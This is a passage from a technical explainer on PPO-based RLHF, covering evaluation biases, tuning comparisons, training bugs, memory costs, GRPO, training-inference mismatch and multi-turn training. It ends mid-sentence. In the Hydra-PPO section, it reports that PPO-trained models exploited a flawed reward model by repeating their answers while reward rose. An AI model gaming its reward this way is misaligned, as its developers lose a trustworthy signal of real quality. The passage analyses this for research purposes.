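PPO's replies in the Cohere experiment averaged 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence. Across the eight methods tested, including two versions of RAFT, reply length and win rate have a rank correlation of 0.83. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and it may favour longer ones. But the short replies may have been worse, since a single sentence is often a poor answer to a request for advice. The study did not compare replies of equal length.

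Huang's team did compare summaries of similar length. PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's and won more often overall, but they also won at every length, so length explained only part of the gain. In a separate test, normalising the rewards in each batch made PPO's summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar length, the versions with and without normalisation did about equally well, which shows that a small change in the code can alter a win rate mainly by altering length.

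Reply length does not explain PPO's high perplexity in Cohere's experiments. The model trained with vanilla policy gradient produced replies more than twice as long as the PPO model's, with almost the same perplexity.

The choice of judge can also change the ranking of similar models. People and GPT-4 compared RAFT with both of Dong's PPO models on 100 prompts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred RAFT 67% of the time to the PPO model with the stronger KL penalty and 71% of the time to the one with the weaker penalty, which had higher reward but worse perplexity. People preferred RAFT 83% and 58% of the time, respectively. So the two PPO models did about equally well against RAFT when GPT-4 judged, but the weaker-penalty model did much better than the other when people judged.

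In Xu's human evaluation, GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 60% of comparisons, counting ties as a separate answer. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges, which they list as a limitation. Their 32-point gap is too large to be random error by the judge, but a bias toward longer replies could have widened it.

### An equal search for every algorithm

A fairer test gives each algorithm the same amount of tuning. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues did this at Google in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. For each algorithm, they tried 27 combinations per task, using three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of one further setting.

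The best-performing methods were REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, best-of-n training (a relative of RAFT) and two preference methods, DPO and IPO. PPO was not among them, but it might have done better with a lower learning rate. Its best rate on dialogue was $10^{-7}$, the lowest in this comparison and a tenth of the lowest that the Cohere team had tried.

These results make it less likely that careless tuning alone explains PPO's weak performance at Cohere. They leave the critic's role unclear because Spangher's team didn't vary $\lambda$ for PPO. A plain actor-critic algorithm, which also uses a critic, had reward curves similar to those of the leading methods. The team suspects that PPO holds the policy back by both limiting each update and keeping the policy close to the supervised model.

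The win rates are also imprecise. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged responses to 200 prompts per algorithm, and Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its errors are random, a true win rate $w$ is measured as $0.3 + 0.4w$, so a true rate of 75% is measured as 60%. A sampling error of about 3.5 points in the measured rate then corresponds to almost 9 points in the true rate. The win rates are therefore precise enough to separate good algorithms from bad ones, but not to rank the good ones.

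## When PPO ends with a lower reward than the supervised model

A flawed reward model can explain why people dislike a policy's replies, but not why the policy scores lower than the supervised model under that same reward model. Even when the reward model is flawed, the best policy provably scores at least as high as the supervised model.

### A lower limit on the best policy's reward

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the supervised model, which also serves as the reference model. Its KL divergence from itself is zero, so its penalised reward equals its plain reward. The best policy $\pi^*$ has a penalised reward at least as high:

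$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r].$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has an average reward at least as high as the supervised model's. This holds whenever training could have left the model unchanged, so it also applies to methods that train a small set of added weights. Reward can still fall on some prompts, since the result applies only to the average across them.

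If a policy's reward is below the supervised model's, its penalised reward is lower too, so skipping PPO would have given a better result on the run's own objective. The cause must be failed optimisation, a bug, or an evaluation that differs from training.

For example, suppose the supervised model gives a good reply (reward 1) 80% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise, and $\beta = 0.5$.

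| Situation | Supervised model | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Unlucky updates | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Reversed reward sign | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Perfect optimisation, but test prompts on which the other reply is the good one | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Perfect optimisation, but the supervised model always gives its likeliest reply in the test | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Perfect optimisation, but a second reward model scores the PPO replies 0.5 lower | 0.80 | 0.47 |

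The unlucky updates could come from a critic that predicts a reward of 1.5 when the true average is 0.8. If good replies score 1 and bad ones score 0, a batch of four contains only good replies 41% of the time. Each reply in such a batch has an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes good replies less likely. These errors cancel over many batches, but a short run may end before they do.

In the last three rows, PPO has worked but the comparison is flawed. In dialogue, the earlier turns are part of the prompt, so unfamiliar conversation histories can have the same effect as unfamiliar prompts. Ziegler and colleagues avoided a mismatch in decoding by building the sampling temperature into the policy before training.

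The evaluation may also read the score from the wrong token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output for a summary ending "leave me alone?" was 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". Only the first is a valid score. If PPO makes replies longer and the evaluation cuts more of them off before the marker, this error alone can lower the average.

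### When the penalty becomes a bonus

The proof also fails if the software's estimate of the KL divergence can be negative. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that this can happen when the sampler restricts the policy's choices, for instance by ignoring the end marker until a reply reaches a minimum length.

Suppose the minimum length is 20 tokens, and the policy learns to give the end marker a 50% probability at each position before the minimum, while the reference model gives it almost none. The sampler ignores the marker, so the text doesn't change. But the policy's probability for every other token has halved, so each log ratio is −0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 20 tokens earn a bonus of 1.4 points, and PPO could give up that much real reward without lowering its objective. The FAQ describes the policy as giving the end marker a very low probability, but the bonus requires a high one.

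Hugging Face recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution, with no minimum length and no restriction to the most likely tokens.

### Fifteen runs with small models

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) reports several runs that ended with a lower reward than the supervised model. The researchers trained Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 models with 135 and 360 million. Each model learned to continue texts from three corpora: TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles).

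The reward models learned, without human preference data, to score an original text above one that was cut in half, had its sentences shuffled or came from a different example. Each PPO run lasted 250 steps of 32 replies, for a total of 8,000. The table is sorted by the supervised model's perplexity.

| Model and corpus | Perplexity before → after | Reward before → after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
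| SmolLM2 360M, TinyStories | 5.3 → 5.3 | 1.69 → 2.41 | +0.724 |
| Pythia 410M, TinyStories | 6.5 → 7.3 | −4.28 → −2.92 | +1.355 |
| SmolLM2 135M, TinyStories | 7.0 → 7.4 | −0.92 → −0.69 | +0.226 |
| SmolLM2 360M, news | 12.7 → 12.8 | 2.36 → 2.36 | −0.001 |
| Pythia 160M, TinyStories | 13.5 → 13.5 | −8.52 → −8.28 | +0.238 |
| Pythia 410M, news | 16.2 → 17.1 | 1.20 → 0.94 | −0.259 |
| SmolLM2 360M, WikiText | 16.7 → 16.9 | 2.71 → 2.98 | +0.272 |
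| SmolLM2 135M, news | 18.8 → 19.2 | 0.22 → 0.03 | −0.194 |
| SmolLM2 135M, WikiText | 24.4 → 25.1 | −0.44 → −0.42 | +0.015 |
| Pythia 410M, WikiText | 25.4 → 27.5 | 1.14 → 0.10 | −1.043 |
| Pythia 160M, news | 29.4 → 29.4 | −8.52 → −8.71 | −0.198 |
| Pythia 70M, TinyStories | 51.4 → 51.2 | 6.61 → 6.53 | −0.075 |
| Pythia 160M, WikiText | 53.5 → 53.2 | −8.40 → −8.35 | +0.044 |
| Pythia 70M, news | 70.3 → 70.5 | 6.22 → 6.04 | −0.187 |
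| Pythia 70M, WikiText | 115.1 → 116.7 | 5.81 → 5.75 | −0.062 |

Reward fell in eight of the fifteen runs, but only the drop for Pythia 410M on WikiText was statistically significant. The only significant gains were for the two largest models on TinyStories and for SmolLM2 360M on WikiText. Each row has its own reward model, so rewards in different rows are not on the same scale.

Pythia 410M on WikiText lost a full point of reward and its perplexity rose by 8%, so both measures got worse. Better continuations were almost certainly available. The supervised model's rewards had a standard deviation of 2.89, partly because some prompts score higher than others. Even if only a quarter of the variance came from different continuations of the same prompt, and rewards were roughly Gaussian, the best policy at a KL divergence of 1 nat from the supervised model would gain about 2 points. The loss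 therefore suggests a problem with the optimisation or the evaluation.

### Does perplexity predict failure?

Every gain above 0.2 came from a supervised model with a perplexity below 20. The largest gain from a model with a perplexity above 20 was 0.044. Haque and colleagues explain this with a "capacity-headroom hypothesis", under which PPO needs both a fluent supervised model and a reward model that can tell good text from bad. A fluent model writes text similar to the reward model's training data, but the reward model cannot reliably judge a weak model's text, so the training signal is mostly noise. They call the threshold of 20 an empirical rule for their corpora and model sizes, not a universal one.

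PPO texts tend to be less likely to outscore supervised ones when the supervised model has a higher perplexity, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between perplexity and the estimated chance of outscoring. The corpus also predicts failure. No model gained from PPO on news, although three of the five had a perplexity below 20, whereas every model except the smallest gained on TinyStories. Among models with a perplexity above 20, higher perplexity did not bring larger losses in reward.

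The news results could still fit the hypothesis if the reward model was uninformative. This is plausible, since a fluent model may rarely make the crude errors that the reward model learned to detect. But the rule doesn't specify how good the reward model must be, so a failure below 20 can't refute it.

Each reward model was also built from the supervised model it later scored, so a weak policy probably had a weak reward model. A better test would use the same corpus and reward model throughout, start PPO from several checkpoints of one model's supervised training, and repeat each run with different seeds. The Fudan run that skipped supervised fine-tuning also received a lower reward, but it differed in more than perplexity.

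The confidence intervals in the small-model study reflect variation among 200 test prompts, not among repeated runs, which can give very different results. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues failed with the same code and settings as the other two. A different seed could therefore reverse the sign of many of the changes in the table.

The gains are also in proxy reward, since neither people nor a separate model judged the texts. SmolLM2 360M gained 0.27 points of reward on WikiText, while its word overlap with the reference texts, measured by ROUGE-1, fell from 0.206 to 0.141. The meaning of the threshold is uncertain too, because the paper describes perplexity as measured on generated text in one place and on reference text in another.

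### Adapters that never change

Haque and colleagues also describe three faults in PPO training and a repair for each. The first concerns LoRA, which freezes a model's weights $W_0$ and trains a small adapter, the matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the effective weights are

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ sets its scale. In some versions of the software, PPO treated the supervised model's adapter as frozen. The program wrote replies, scored them and computed losses, but the policy stayed the same.

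A likely cause is loading a saved adapter without setting the `is_trainable` option. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Retraining a peft model after loading* says users must set it when they load an adapter they want to keep training.

A frozen policy can appear slightly better or worse than the supervised model by chance, so the fault may not be visible in the reward curve. Pythia 70M's rewards on TinyStories had a standard deviation of 1.63, so the average over 32 replies would vary by about 0.29 from batch to batch even without learning. Pythia 70M's drop of 0.075 in the main experiment is only half its standard error.

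In another forum thread, *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a user reports that six quality scores for a 7-billion-parameter model were the same to the last digit before and after PPO, although rewards had varied during training. A respondent suspects frozen layers. The script trained on only ten examples. It also saved the model to a different folder from the one named in its settings, so the evaluation may have loaded the wrong model.

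The fix is to merge the adapter into the main weights and attach a new one that initially has no effect. The policy then starts out identical to the supervised model, and the merged weights also serve as the reference model. Hugging Face lists the same kind of merge as an option for DPO.

### Importance ratios in low precision

The second fault arises when PPO computes the importance ratio in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is common in model training. The ratio is the exponential of the difference between two log probabilities. With seven bits for the fraction, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, so small differences get lost or exaggerated:

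| Quantity | Exact | In bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Old log probability | −10.03 | −10.00 |
| New log probability | −10.04 | −10.0625 |
| Importance ratio | 0.990 | 0.939 |

The token has become 1% less likely, but PPO records a drop of 6%. A change from −10.00 to −10.03 would disappear altogether.

Haque and colleagues report ratios above a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and attribute them to this subtraction. Rounding the two log probabilities cannot produce such a ratio. When they are between −8 and −16, rounding changes the ratio by a factor of at most $e^{0.0625}$, or 1.06. A factor of a million requires an error of 13.8 nats, which rounding could cause only for log probabilities below about −2,000. The error must therefore arise earlier in the network or elsewhere in the code.

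The paper's definitions are also inconsistent. Its ratio compares the policy with the supervised model instead of the policy that generated the batch, and the software skips any minibatch whose average ratio exceeds 5. The target for the KL penalty is 6 nats per token, at which the average ratio would be at least $e^6$, or about 400. Updates would stop long before the policy reached that target, so at least one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

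Experiments on larger models give better evidence that precision matters. The rounding mismatch that Hugging Face found in its RLOO tests also arises in the many systems where one program generates the replies and another computes the gradients. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time. With bfloat16, Dr.GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before falling. With FP16, which has ten fraction bits, training was stable and accuracy reached about 99%. Keeping bfloat16 for training but generating replies in 32-bit precision also prevented the collapse, though generation took nearly three times as long.

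Small errors can accumulate over a reply. *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.0122 between the two programs' token log probabilities in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in FP16, for a 4-billion-parameter model. If every error had the same sign, the ratio for a 1,000-token reply would be off by a factor of about 200,000 in bfloat16 and 5 in FP16. If the errors were independent and roughly Gaussian, the typical factors would be only 1.6 and 1.07. In the *Relax* experiment, FP16 made early learning faster, but both formats reached nearly the same final reward. Neither study used PPO, but GRPO and PPO both use the importance ratio.

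Haque and colleagues fix this by using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO. They also set dropout, which distorts the ratio, to zero. An example in Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft with trl to finetune 8-bit models* gives the adapter 5% dropout, so anyone copying it should check that the trainer switches dropout off. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* advises users to investigate if the average ratio is far from 1, for example 0.1 or 2.

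### Extreme rewards

The third fault is collapse caused by a few very high rewards, which produce advantages large enough to push the policy towards text that is very unlikely under the reference model. Haque and colleagues normalise the rewards and clip them at three standard deviations, much as PPO-max does. This can slow the collapse but does not remove its cause.

Capping rewards can also lower the original reward even when optimisation succeeds. Suppose 10% of the supervised model's replies score 10 and the rest score 0, for an average of 1. A fixed cap of 3 reduces that average to 0.3. A policy whose replies all score 0.5 then has a higher capped reward than the supervised model, but only half its original reward. The proof still holds for the capped reward, but it doesn't cover the original reward used in the evaluation.

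As a last safeguard, the software restores the previous weights if an update produces infinite or undefined values. This does not catch a policy that writes nonsense while its weights are still finite.

Haque and colleagues tested the repairs on Pythia 70M with TinyStories. Reward did not change with the adapter frozen. When they unfroze the adapter but used no reference model, the run failed in its first small batch. With all the repairs, the run completed 250 steps but did not produce a better model than the supervised one. This is the same configuration whose reward fell by 0.075 in the main results. Because the team did not test the repairs separately, we can't tell which ones were necessary.

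## The cost of scaling PPO to larger models

Larger models avoid some of the failures of small ones, but training them with PPO takes more memory and compute. A run has to hold four models in memory and generate new replies throughout training. Developers have reduced these requirements by sharing weights between models, dropping the critic and generating replies with separate software. Some of these changes have introduced new ways for training to fail.

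### Memory for four models

Suppose the policy, critic, reward model and reference model each have 7 billion parameters. Training usually combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers (mixed precision) and uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. Each parameter of a trained model then takes up about 16 bytes:

- 2 for the 16-bit weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, which preserves small updates
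- 8 for Adam's two averages

A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

That is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold, even without counting activations, the intermediate results that the software stores to compute gradients. Four 70-billion-parameter models would need 2,520 GB, and therefore at least 32 such GPUs.

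### Why writing replies is slow

To generate each token of a reply, the GPU must read all the policy's weights from memory. An A100 GPU reads about 2,000 GB per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes at least 7 milliseconds per token, or 3.5 seconds for a 500-token reply. A gradient step is more efficient because it processes all the tokens of a finished reply at once.

Generating many replies together is faster because they share each pass through the weights. But each unfinished reply needs memory, about half a megabyte per token for Llama 2 7B. A GPU with 60 GB free can generate about 120 replies of 1,000 tokens at once, while one with 10 GB free can generate only 20, so a shortage of memory also slows generation.

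*OpenRLHF* profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B and found that generation took 80% of the time. It then spread the four models over different GPUs and generated replies with vLLM, a program designed for fast generation. The table gives the time for 1,024 prompts. The totals include scoring the replies and copying the updated weights to vLLM.

| Model size | GPUs | Generation | Gradient steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
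| 7 billion | 16 | 263 s | 171 s | 471 s |
| 70 billion | 32 | 2,253 s | 1,801 s | 4,489 s |

At these speeds, a run on 80,000 prompts would take about 10 hours for the smaller model and four days for the larger one, which also uses twice as many GPUs.

### Hydra-PPO

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the four models to one. Its method, Hydra-PPO, first trains a single model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a reward score. It then adds separate LoRA adapters for the policy and the critic. Switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model, and switching off the critic's recovers the reward model.

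Ordinary LoRA saves most of the optimiser's memory because it trains only the adapters, but the usual version of PPO with LoRA still loads four full models. The table shows measurements for Llama 7B on one 80 GB GPU of an eight-GPU machine. "Joined" Hydra-PPO uses the same adapter for the policy and the critic.

| Method | Replies at a time | Memory for models | Total memory | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
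| PPO with LoRA | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.8 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.5 s |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.0 s |

Hydra-PPO used the freed memory to process four replies at a time, which cut the time per reply by 65%. Generating and scoring replies became faster, while the gradient steps took slightly longer. The team could not run PPO on the full set of weights, which they estimated would have needed 220 GB per GPU.

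The joined version was highly unstable, and the team took several attempts to find working settings. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the policy and critic amplifies PPO's usual instability. A plausible reason is that when the two share an adapter, a gradient step for the critic also changes the policy. PPO's clipping cannot prevent this because it removes only the gradient from the policy's own objective.

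GPT-4 compared all the models with one another. The table gives each model's expected win rate against the others.

| Model | Average of four datasets | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| PPO with LoRA | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Hydra supervised | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 46.5% | 40.4% |

On StackExchange, a dataset of questions with answers that users had voted on, two of the three PPO methods did worse than the supervised models they started from. Both had learned to repeat their answers. The team had confirmed that reward rose in every run, so PPO had exploited the reward model. They kept the version with the highest reward from each run, unless training had obviously diverged. When the reward model is flawed, this tends to select a version that exploits it.

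The model trained with Hydra-PPO did not produce repetitive text, but its training used a different reward model, so this result is not evidence that sharing weights prevents over-optimisation. With the smaller base model OPT 1.3B, PPO with LoRA beat Hydra-PPO 56.6% to 52.3% on average over two datasets.

### Larger policies gain less

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies benefited less from PPO, which may make the extra cost of training them harder to justify. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mainly on reasoning tasks. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

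Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may explain why larger policies gain less from RLHF. But larger policies gained less even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model being smaller than the policy can't be the whole explanation. Larger policies also start with higher scores and have fewer mistakes to correct. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model.

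Spending more in other ways also brought diminishing returns:

- **More samples:** Most of the benefit came from raising the number of replies per prompt from one to four. With 16, scores on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, fell. The team enlarged the batches in proportion, so the benefit may be partly due to batch size.
- **More prompts:** The team collected over 200,000 prompts. Benchmark scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising.
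- **A larger reward model:** With four replies per prompt, moving from 9 to 32 billion parameters raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average on five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 before PPO. On AlignBench, the smaller reward model gave better results.
- **More reward data:** Adding new maths questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The team measured this with best-of-n sampling, and PPO captured only part of the gains that best-of-n achieved.

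### GRPO

The critic accounts for 112 of the 252 GB in the calculation above. DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). According to the paper, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and learning accurate predictions for every token is hard when only the last token receives a reward.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Every token in reply $i$ gets the same advantage:

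$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Like RLOO, it judges each reply against the others to the same prompt. It needs no critic, which reduces the four-model total to 140 GB. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its large general model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

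GRPO saves memory but needs several replies to each prompt. The original experiments used 64, and Lambert notes that GRPO often samples far more per prompt than PPO does. GRPO also cannot separate the good and bad parts of a reply. If a reply with nine accurate sentences and one false one scores below average, training makes all ten less likely.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, four replies that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the small differences in the first group are errors in a learned reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as from real differences in quality.

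Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, may lose less in practice than PPO's design suggests. According to *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), PPO's critics can distinguish between replies but fail to track how the expected reward changes within one reply. In the *EVPO* experiments, the sign of a critic's explained variance predicted whether the critic helped. When explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's predictions from the rewards adds noise.

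Hou's team found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO in final benchmark scores. Reward rose more steadily with PPO, while the model trained with GRPO moved further from the supervised model and produced longer replies. The team also had to shrink GRPO's negative rewards to stabilise its training.

### Batch size decides whether a critic pays

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain when each method works better. They describe an algorithm's updates by two numbers. The alignment $c$ measures how closely the average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimates from individual replies vary. For a batch of $B$ replies, the expected match with the ideal direction is approximately

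$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A critic can reduce the noise, but its errors can also lower the alignment, and a larger batch reduces only the noise. Suppose PPO has alignment $c = 0.8$ and noise $\nu = 400$, while GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. PPO leads by 0.39 to 0.23 with 128 replies, but GRPO leads by 0.85 to 0.78 with 8,192.

More than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, broadly fit this pattern. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on computer terminal tasks, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO needed 18–29% less compute than PPO.

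PPO's critics were given the hidden tests used to grade each task, which would not normally be possible in RLHF because open-ended chat has no such tests. The terminal results also come from only one training seed per setting.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Generation programs such as vLLM and the programs that compute gradients can give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights, as in the FP16 experiments by Qi and colleagues. One reason is that they add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The training data are then off-policy even if every reply was generated with the current weights.

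The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but as low as 0.01 in the training program, and reports that a single such token could trigger a collapse.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference in log odds, $\varepsilon$, between the two programs. If the training program gives a token probability $p$, the ratio of its probability to the generation program's is

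$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.006 for one with a probability of 0.99. Multiplying each token's gradient by $k$ corrects the mismatch on average, but a few very large ratios can make the updates very noisy. Some developers therefore cap the ratio or discard tokens with extreme values. Others reduce the mismatch itself, for instance by using FP16 or by making both programs use the same sub-networks.

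*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that this mismatch can ruin a training run. The researchers wrote a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths with REINFORCE, once with this program and once with vLLM. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with the matching program.

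PPO's clipping did not solve the problem when the team trained a smaller model with GRPO. In one version, the training program recalculated the old probabilities itself. Both probabilities in the importance ratio therefore came from the same program, and the ratio did not reflect the mismatch. The measured KL divergence also looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

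### Replies from an older policy

In synchronous training, the GPUs that compute gradients sit idle until the slowest reply is finished. Asynchronous training keeps both these GPUs and the ones generating replies busy, but a reply may then come from a policy several updates older than the one being trained. Some systems load new weights halfway through a reply, so its beginning and end come from different policies.

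Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, separate the two sources of off-policy data:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generation program assigned to the token when sampling it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training program assigns to it with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the current policy. The first factor measures the software mismatch and needs a strict filter. The second measures how far the policy has changed, which PPO's clipping is meant to limit.

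Suppose these probabilities are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so the factors are 1.25 and 1.2. By the time the reply reaches the training program, however, the old weights may be gone, along with the logits (the raw scores needed to calculate $\pi_{\text{old}}$). If the program substitutes a newer policy that gives the token a probability of 0.29, the factors become 1.45 and 1.03. Clipping is then based on a change of only 3% instead of 20%, and the filter may discard the token because of a change caused by training.

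Saving every old version that is still in use solves the problem exactly, but it takes a lot of resources. Guan's team also tested a moving average of recent weights as a less demanding substitute. The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model on simulated retail customer service and in-store tasks.

| Source of the old probabilities | Retail | In-store | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
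| Newer policy | 65.4% | 18.3% | – |
| Moving average | 67.8% | 33.4% | 15 GB |
| Saved old versions | 69.7% | 34.6% | 76 GB |

Other developers limit the damage with simpler rules. *Motif 3* (2026) discards replies more than one update old and keeps importance weights between 0.2 and 5. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a system that continues unfinished replies with the updated model weights and caps the importance ratio at 2.

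*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO makes delays worse because it can't use any reply until the whole group is complete. PPO can use each reply as soon as it arrives because its baseline comes from the critic.

### Where PPO stands now

PPO is no longer the standard choice for training open reasoning models. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a common method that replaces PPO's critic with several sampled replies to the same prompt. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. They also describe renewed interest in critics, and their results suggest that critics are most useful when generating large batches of replies takes too many resources. GRPO still uses PPO's clipped objective.

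Many recent recipes are for maths, programming and agent tasks, where software can check the result. This affects which safeguards developers keep. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training without the KL penalty towards the supervised model and says that other large open systems also omit it. Omitting it is riskier in RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model.

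## Training on the last turn or on the whole conversation

Most of the dialogue experiments so far trained only the last reply in each conversation and took the earlier turns from a dataset. This shortcut lets developers use single-turn code on multi-turn data, but the policy is trained on conversations that other models produced, and it isn't rewarded for the effect of an early reply on later turns. Even a perfect reward model and optimiser would not fix these two faults.

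### A five-turn example

Suppose the conversation about the yellowing basil has five turns. In the stored version, a careful assistant asked about watering, advised letting the soil dry, then answered questions about light and fertiliser. In the fifth message, the user asks whether to repot the plant. Last-turn training uses everything up to and including that message as the prompt and trains the model only on its reply about repotting.

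When deployed, the policy writes all five replies. Suppose it has a 10% chance at each turn of making a mistake that the careful assistant never made, such as recommending more water. Any such mistake stays in the transcript.

| Turn | Earlier mistake in the transcript, training | Earlier mistake in the transcript, use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 19% |
| 4 | 0% | 27% |
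| 5 | 0% | 34% |

A third of the policy's final replies therefore follow a transcript unlike any in its training data, which is a case of covariate shift. The policy has also had no training in correcting its own bad advice. Anthropic had encountered the same mismatch in its 2022 study when it tested its final model in live conversations.

The problem grows faster than the conversation. If the policy makes a mistake with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ turns, the expected number of replies that follow a mistake is

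$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^{h-1}\big) \approx \epsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.10 replies in a five-turn conversation and 0.44 in a ten-turn one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) derives a bound that compounds similarly and concludes that training on stored context optimises a biased objective.

The other fault concerns the question about watering. Suppose a reward model scores that question 0.3 and an immediate guess at the cause 0.5, because the question doesn't solve the problem yet. The question leads to a correct diagnosis and a finished conversation that scores 0.9, while the guess leads to one that scores 0.5. If the dataset includes the first turn as a separate example, training makes the question less likely. Otherwise, the question gets no training signal.

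More careful annotators would not solve this. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rater can hardly tell whether asking or answering is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next. *ARC*, a 2026 paper on open-ended agents, describes a related difficulty for methods such as GRPO that compare several replies to one prompt. When asking and answering are both reasonable, a reward model's general bias towards one style can determine which replies get a positive advantage.

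### Comparing two continuations

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both faults with a method called REFUEL. (This is a different team from the one that measured over-optimisation in 2022.) The policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, where it writes two replies and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, and the difference between the scores indicates which reply was better.

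Let $s$ be the transcript at the chosen turn and $Q(s,y)$ the average final reward if the current policy $\pi_t$ gives reply $y$ and then carries on as usual. Each iteration looks for the policy that maximises

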